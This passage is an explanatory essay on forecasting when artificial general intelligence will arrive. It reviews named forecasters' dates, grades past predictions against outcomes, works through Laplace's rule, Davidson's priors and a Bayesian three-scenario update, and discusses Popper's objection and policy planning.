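Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast. In 2011 he gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that date for what he calls minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can. Full AGI, which could also compose symphonies and invent scientific theories, would follow three to six years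 later, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast most often. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By January 2026 they had moved their forecast later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on The Guardian, reports that they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s, though Kokotajlo's own median estimate was late 2029.

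In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved that median to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon needed to fully automate programming from three years to one.

By November the group had revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI assistance has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of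 their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of a fully automated research staff in 2027 below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. His worry has merit, because Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence from the study that prompted the change.

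Erdil's last widely reported date was much later. In a 2023 debate with Kokotajlo, his median estimate for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was 40 years away. By April 2025 he had brought that forward to about 2045. He may have changed it again, given how much he now expects from AI in video games.

Marcus wrote in the spring that AGI won't arrive this decade. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, saw essentially no chance of it within seven years, and a month later put the chance by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard declines to guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away. Declining to guess is easier to defend than putting the chance by 2032 so low. A chance below 1 in 1,000 leaves almost no room for a mistake in the argument, and one of Bouchard's main pieces of evidence, the lack of novel ideas from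 language models, no longer held within six months.

| Forecaster | Latest forecast | Given in | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 35 to 65% for automating all white-collar work before 2028 | November 2026 | Later in 2025, then earlier |
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | Later in 2025, then earlier |
| Legg | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, full AGI three to six years later | September 2026 | None |
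| Marcus | Not this decade | Spring 2026 | None |
| Erdil | About 2045 for remote work | April 2025 | Earlier |
| Bouchard | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 | November 2025 | None |

Some of these people disagree less than their dates suggest. If a minimal version of AGI arrived in 2028 and full AGI in 2031, Legg and Marcus would both be right.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

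| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
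| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical miss was even larger.

Todd also says that most people expected METR's 80 percent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it got there in April. The institute's figures are less clear-cut. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so at that point AI had beaten only the public's forecast. (Naam's figure of four hours for the same model would beat all three.)

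Todd's conclusion still holds because the horizon kept growing. Naam's calculations from this fall imply a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models. If they are right, AI has already passed eight hours. In the spring, the median expert expected it to reach that length by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

The date of 2054 for mathematics comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey and is close to the date from the previous survey. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which means 2050. The 2024 date makes little sense next to the date for every task, because the researchers expected machines to do everything better than people by 2042 but not to solve a famous mathematical problem until 2054.

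LEAP's experts came closer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. This one result doesn't prove that the experts judged badly, because events with a 10 percent chance do happen. Todd had given 7 percent by the end of 2027.

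### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. In October he said this had come true inside Anthropic, though Bouchard denied it later that year. If Amodei was right, his prediction was about a month late for his own company. By Todd's rule for company leaders, it would be up to a year late. There is no reliable figure for the share of all code that AI writes.

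AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei's forecast as missed. It had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20 percent hit rate doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

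The *AI 2027* scenario has been more accurate than its reputation suggests. Kokotajlo's group estimated in August that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at around $65 billion.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. AI has exceeded forecasts on tests and sales, but several predictions of when it would take over people's work were too early.

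### What beaten forecasts say about AGI

A surprising test score is evidence about AGI only if the test requires some of the abilities that AI still lacks. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro have answers that are easy to check, as does much of the mathematics that AI solved this year, so rapid progress on all three is closer to one surprise than to three separate ones.

Part of the error came from misreading how test scores grow. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees the first rise and then adds two points a year will predict scores that are far too low, even if they have a sound view of how fast AI is improving.

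METR's horizon is more relevant because it concerns long tasks and reliability. Kokotajlo's group has long relied on it, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now also use AI companies' revenue and the amount by which AI speeds up engineers. Revenue is harder to inflate by training for a test, since customers pay only for what they find useful. However, customers may find an assistant very useful even if it leaves the planning and learning to them.

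Hassabis has proposed a test much closer to his own definition of AGI, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Beating a forecast on that test would be much better evidence about AGI than a score of 94 percent on FrontierMath.

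The researchers whose forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late also gave the 2042 date for every task. Because they underestimated AI where the outcome is known, they may be underestimating it elsewhere. This is a good reason to move the survey dates somewhat earlier, but a weaker one for abilities such as learning on the job, where no comparable forecasts can be checked yet.

LEAP's panelists have revised their forecasts cautiously. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity, experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89. They now expect faster progress than the experts do on both AGI and METR's time horizon.

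### A date for each missing ability

None of these surveys or forecasters follows Bouchard's proposal to estimate a separate date for each ability AI still lacks. AI Impacts asks about many milestones, but they are tasks rather than abilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment processing site or fine-tune a language model by 2028. LEAP asked this spring which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Kokotajlo's group forecasts stages in the automation of AI research. Bouchard hasn't supplied the dates either, and thinks guesses beyond the next ten years or so are hopeless.

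Bouchard is probably right that separate questions would produce later dates. People who were asked about particular jobs before all jobs gave much later dates than those asked about every task at once. But later dates aren't necessarily more accurate. The question about a famous mathematical problem was very specific, and it produced the least accurate forecast of all. It is much easier to think of reasons why a particular hard problem will take decades than to imagine the method that will solve it.

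A survey of this kind would also need to ask forecasters how much sooner they would expect long-range planning if researchers solved learning on the job in 2029. Six separate dates can't show whether a forecaster expects the abilities to arrive independently or through a shared advance, which greatly affects the chance of getting all six soon.

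## Turning the evidence into probabilities

The simplest forecast of AGI uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build it for 70 years, since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and haven't succeeded. This is a good starting point because all other evidence takes more judgment to interpret.

### Seventy years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to an unbroken run of failures. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance p of arriving in every year, and at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely.

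For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In 1956 someone using this method would have put the chance of 70 straight failures at 1/71 and the chance of 71 at 1/72. After 70 failures, the chance of one more is therefore 1/72 divided by 1/71, or 71/72, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance of ten more failures is 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 12 percent.

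The assumption behind these figures seems unreasonable, even though the figures themselves look reasonable. It implies that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years, when even Simon allowed 20 years. It also makes the early forecasts depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade to 99 percent. Today's ten-year forecast stays at about 12 percent with either unit, because the long run of failures now matters much more than the choice of unit.

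### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50 percent with a more realistic first-trial probability, the chance of success one would have given to the first year of research. If that is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

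1/(N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers an N of 300, which implies an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years. Seventy years without AGI then lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.6 percent.

Davidson arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement. The median time to reach 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved was 75 years, which suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/75. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he also made a more cautious estimate, a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. He also argued that if scientists are working on ten transformative technologies at once and the world gets fewer than one every 20 years, the figure for each should be below 1/100. The mathematical conjectures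 on Wikipedia gave 1/170, though he thought them the least relevant comparison. He called all these arguments fairly weak and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

Davidson then tried counting trials by effort instead of by years. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI. He chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing at about 11 percent, so each year contained more trials. In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power of the largest training run. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

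| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then, so earlier failures may be weak evidence. Davidson combined the approaches and put the overall chance at 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent.

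The computing figures depend heavily on future spending. Davidson's estimate was about 11 percent if the most expensive training run of 2036 cost $100 million and 20 percent if it cost $100 billion. Sarma and colleagues put the largest runs at $100 million to $1 billion in early 2026, so spending reached his lower figure ten years early. This doesn't necessarily raise the forecast, because the extra computing power has already led to more failed attempts at general AI.

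A rough calculation shows how much the chance of AGI depends on future growth in computing power. If the current scale is 10^26 operations, Davidson's figures imply that the largest training run has grown tenfold about 20 times since 1956. If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow tenfold six more times in the next decade. Laplace's rule, applied to tenfold increases instead of years, then gives a 6/27, or 22 percent, chance of AGI within the decade. If spending stops growing and only the chips improve, the chance is 6 percent. Both figures are on the high side because they keep Laplace's optimistic starting assumption.

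Davidson's calendar-year estimate of the chance of AGI rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 when he assumed that AGI requires two separate achievements instead of one, and to 6.9 when he assumed 100. Waiting for all of them takes much longer than waiting for one, but he held the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25 percent, so adding requirements only moved some of that chance from the early decades to the later ones. He also assumed only that at least one requirement was still missing. The estimate would be lower for someone who thinks that all six of Bouchard's abilities are still missing.

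The first-trial probability in Davidson's framework only states how long one would have expected AGI to take. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, called the method "useless" because research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Years of research are indeed not separate experiments, but anyone who thinks that 70 years of failure is a lot, or a little, is already relying on an expectation of how long AGI should take. A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores how good AI has become. It would give the same forecast whether the best system of 2026 could prove the Riemann hypothesis or barely play checkers.

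### A chance that AGI is impossible

The calculations so far assume that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Suppose instead that someone in 1956 thought there was a 10 percent chance that AGI was impossible in principle. Each year of failure raises that probability, by an amount that depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 70 failures | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
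|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 89% | 1.4% |
| 1/10 | 11% | 49% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 11% | 0.8% |

Seventy years without AGI raise the probability that it is impossible from 10 percent to 89 percent under Laplace's assumption, but only to 12 percent if the first-trial probability is 1/300. Seventy failures are certain if AGI is impossible, but under Laplace's assumption they have only a 1 in 71 chance if it is possible. Observing them therefore multiplies the odds of impossibility by 71, from 1:9 to 71:9. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 failures are likely even if AGI is possible, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.23.

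So the person who was most optimistic in 1956 ends up the most convinced that AGI can't be built. This is strange, because the evidence also fits the much simpler explanation that the early optimism was wrong. Davidson found the same pattern with a 20 percent prior and took it as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. People who argue that AGI must be impossible because so many years have passed without it are assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that it should have been easy.

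### Updating across the three scenarios

A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to account for the other evidence. They assign each scenario a prior probability, multiply it by the likelihood of the evidence (how probable the evidence would be if that scenario were true), and divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100 percent.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They are meant to show how the calculation works and where its result is sensitive to the inputs. The priors are 20 percent for a sudden solution, 50 percent for gradual progress and 30 percent for a barrier. In the two counts of technological history, 8 and 32 percent of technologies had large jumps. Twenty percent lies between those figures, though a jump in one technology isn't the same as several abilities arriving together. Thirty percent is generous for a permanent barrier. It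 has to cover both impossibility and the chance that a catastrophe or a lack of resources ends the research for good.

This year's results in mathematics, for example, showed that one cause can solve many old problems within months, which is what a sudden solution needs. They therefore get a likelihood of 0.5 under that scenario, 0.3 under gradual progress and 0.1 under a barrier. Multiplying each scenario's prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a sudden solution, 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 for gradual progress and 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 for a barrier. These add up to 0.28, so the new probability of a sudden solution is 0.10/0.28, or about 36 percent, up from 20 percent.

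The next piece of evidence is that tests of learning on the job had shown little improvement by this summer. That is quite likely if there is a barrier (0.8). It is somewhat less likely if a sudden solution is coming (0.6), since a long stall could come before a breakthrough, and less likely still under gradual progress (0.5), which should produce visible gains along the way.

| | Sudden solution | Gradual progress | Barrier |
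|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Likelihood of the mathematics results | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the mathematics results | 36% | 54% | 11% |
| Likelihood of little movement on learning on the job | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so replacing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same result. The stall barely changes the probabilities because its three likelihoods are so similar. By October, models had begun to gain a little from practice on Epoch AI's board game test. If this gain is half as likely under a barrier as under either of the other scenarios, the barrier's probability drops from 15 to 8 percent.

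The 0.1 is the most doubtful number in the table. A barrier to general AI has to block only one ability, so it could prevent AI from learning on the job but not from proving theorems.

### A skeptic and an optimist

A skeptic might say the mathematics results have no bearing on the missing abilities because a computer can check proofs. In that case, the three likelihoods are equal and the results don't change the probabilities. An optimist might think the results are stronger evidence of a common cause than the middle case assumes. The two would probably also start from different priors. Each cell lists the numbers for sudden solution, gradual progress and barrier, in that order.

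| Input | Skeptic | Middle case | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5 / 45 / 50% | 20 / 50 / 30% | 50 / 45 / 5% |
| Likelihood of the mathematics results | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| Likelihood of little movement on learning on the job | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| Result | 3 / 32 / 65% | 38 / 47 / 15% | 74 / 25 / 1% |

All three people have seen the same evidence, yet their probabilities for a sudden solution range from 3 to 74 percent. We can find which input causes this spread by starting from the middle case and changing one input at a time, first to the skeptic's version and then to the optimist's.

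| Input changed | Sudden solution | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 12% to 68% | 33% to 2% |
| Mathematics results | 20% to 46% | 39% to 13% |
| Learning on the job | 28% to 38% | 19% to 13% |

The prior matters most, just as the first-trial probability did in Davidson's calculation. For the barrier, though, how we interpret the mathematics results matters nearly as much. It is therefore more useful to debate whether success at proofs is evidence about the ability to learn a job than to debate the exact scores on tests of learning.

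The skeptic started with odds of 1 to 10 for a sudden solution against a barrier and the optimist with 10 to 1, a hundredfold difference. In the middle case, the mathematics results favor a sudden solution over a barrier by 5 to 1. The skeptic would need about three independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach the optimist's starting odds.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Each new result should be weighed by how likely it was given the scenario and all the evidence already counted, because independent pieces of evidence are hard to find. The October release, the Yang–Mills proof and the Riemann proof all came from models that had recently become much better at problems with checkable answers. Once the October release had happened, another famous proof in November was fairly likely under every scenario, so it should have changed the probabilities only slightly. Treating the three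 results as independent, each with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, would wrongly raise the probability of a sudden solution from 20 to 64 percent and reduce that of the barrier to under 1 percent, before any other evidence.

Skeptics make the same mistake if they count the 15 failed forecasts of human-level AI and the years without AGI as separate evidence. Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting groups and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

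Double counting can also enter through the prior. Someone who sets a prior of 20 percent for a sudden solution today, with the Riemann proof in mind, and then updates on that proof has counted it twice. One way to avoid this is to choose the prior you would have defended in, say, December 2025, though hindsight makes that difficult.

### From scenarios to dates

A sudden solution could come as late as the 2090s, so a 38 percent chance of one does not mean a 38 percent chance of AGI soon. To forecast AGI by a particular year, one has to estimate the chance of AGI by then under each scenario and combine the results.

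Suppose that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036 if the solution is sudden, a 15 percent chance if progress is gradual, and none if there is a barrier. The middle case then gives

0.38 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.15 = 0.26

or 26 percent. If a sudden solution has only a 20 percent chance of coming by 2036, the result is 15 percent. The optimist, who is 74 percent sure of a sudden solution, would get 41 percent with the earlier timing and 19 percent with the later one. So someone who firmly expects a sudden solution can consistently think AGI by 2036 less likely than someone who doubts it.

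### Can anyone predict new knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper would have objected to the whole exercise. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents it, has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future.
3. So no society can predict its own future history.

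The second step holds because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. Popper allowed conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow". He thought astronomers could predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also distinguished laws from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change.

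The physicist David Deutsch has developed the argument further. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he points out that nobody in 1900 could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy production, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even a forecaster who somehow knew it was coming might have concluded that it would prevent global warming, and would have missed the movement that turned people against it. Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem but not the idea that theories have probabilities that rise as evidence accumulates. In a passage from his book that the blogger Zender quotes, he says we cannot predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses Popper's argument against *AI 2027* and similar forecasts.

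The usual reply is that predicting a discovery's content is different from predicting that someone will make it. Before a coin toss, people know they will soon learn the result, but not what it will be. Russell and Norvig correctly forecast when a computer would beat the world chess champion without knowing how the winning program would work. Nobody could have written out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, but someone could reasonably, and correctly, have guessed that an AI might find one within a few years.

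This reply refutes the claim that such forecasts are logically impossible, but it doesn't show that they are any good. Russell and Norvig had 30 years of ratings and a fairly clear reason for the trend, since faster computers could search more moves. Nobody had a comparable reason to expect the exponent of matrix multiplication to keep falling to 2, and it turned out that it can't. Deutsch's demand for an explanation is a good test of any trend, including METR's time horizon.

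Deutsch accepts some probabilities. He told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision with an asteroid from the asteroid belt, because they have a good explanation of how those asteroids move. But he would not use base rates to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that ends human progress, the way Ord did when he put it at one in six over the next century. Walker also asked about Deutsch's statement that people will overcome aging within a few lifetimes. Deutsch said that it would be a mistake as a prophecy but acceptable as a conjecture about what he expected. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seemed, because most people who give AGI a 20 percent chance by some date would be content to call that a conjecture.

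People also have to act before they know what will happen. Someone who would refuse an even bet on a commercial fusion plant by 2030 evidently thinks it less likely than not, even if they never give a number. Similarly, a government that makes no plans for early AGI is acting as if the chance were small. Writing down the number at least lets other people criticize it, and Popper thought claims should be open to criticism.

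His argument is strongest against inputs that depend on an idea nobody has had yet, such as the date of a new method for learning on the job. Probabilities for those inputs are little more than organized opinion and should have wide ranges. But the objection also applies to confident pessimism. If nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can know that the missing idea won't come by 2032, and Bouchard's chance of less than 1 in 1,000 is as much a prophecy as a predicted date in 2028. The three-scenario calculation withstands this objection mainly as a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, since it shows what follows if one accepts certain inputs.

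### Planning without a date

Given this uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts for building scenarios, not as dates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. Early AGI is also plausible and would also matter enormously.

Some measures are useful under every scenario. Governments need experts who can test AI systems and track their abilities whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a different method. Other measures make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety rules if AGI is near, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly. They also recognize that preparing early has drawbacks, since badly designed rules can favor large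 companies and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss.

The right moment to act also differs by field. Security measures should begin as soon as a dangerous ability exists in a laboratory, before the product is on sale. Help for workers can begin once the effects on employment are measurable, but governments have to set up the retraining and benefit systems years earlier.

Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away, and both are now close. If METR's 50 percent horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it could reach two work weeks around the turn of the year. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour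 research tasks, though that is not the same as automating nearly half of the research.

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting a trigger set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. A trigger is most useful for weighing the three scenarios if it is much more likely under some of them than others. An AI proof of another famous theorem would now be a poor choice. A better one would be an AI system that keeps improving at an unfamiliar job for six months, because that would be strong evidence against a barrier to learning on the job.
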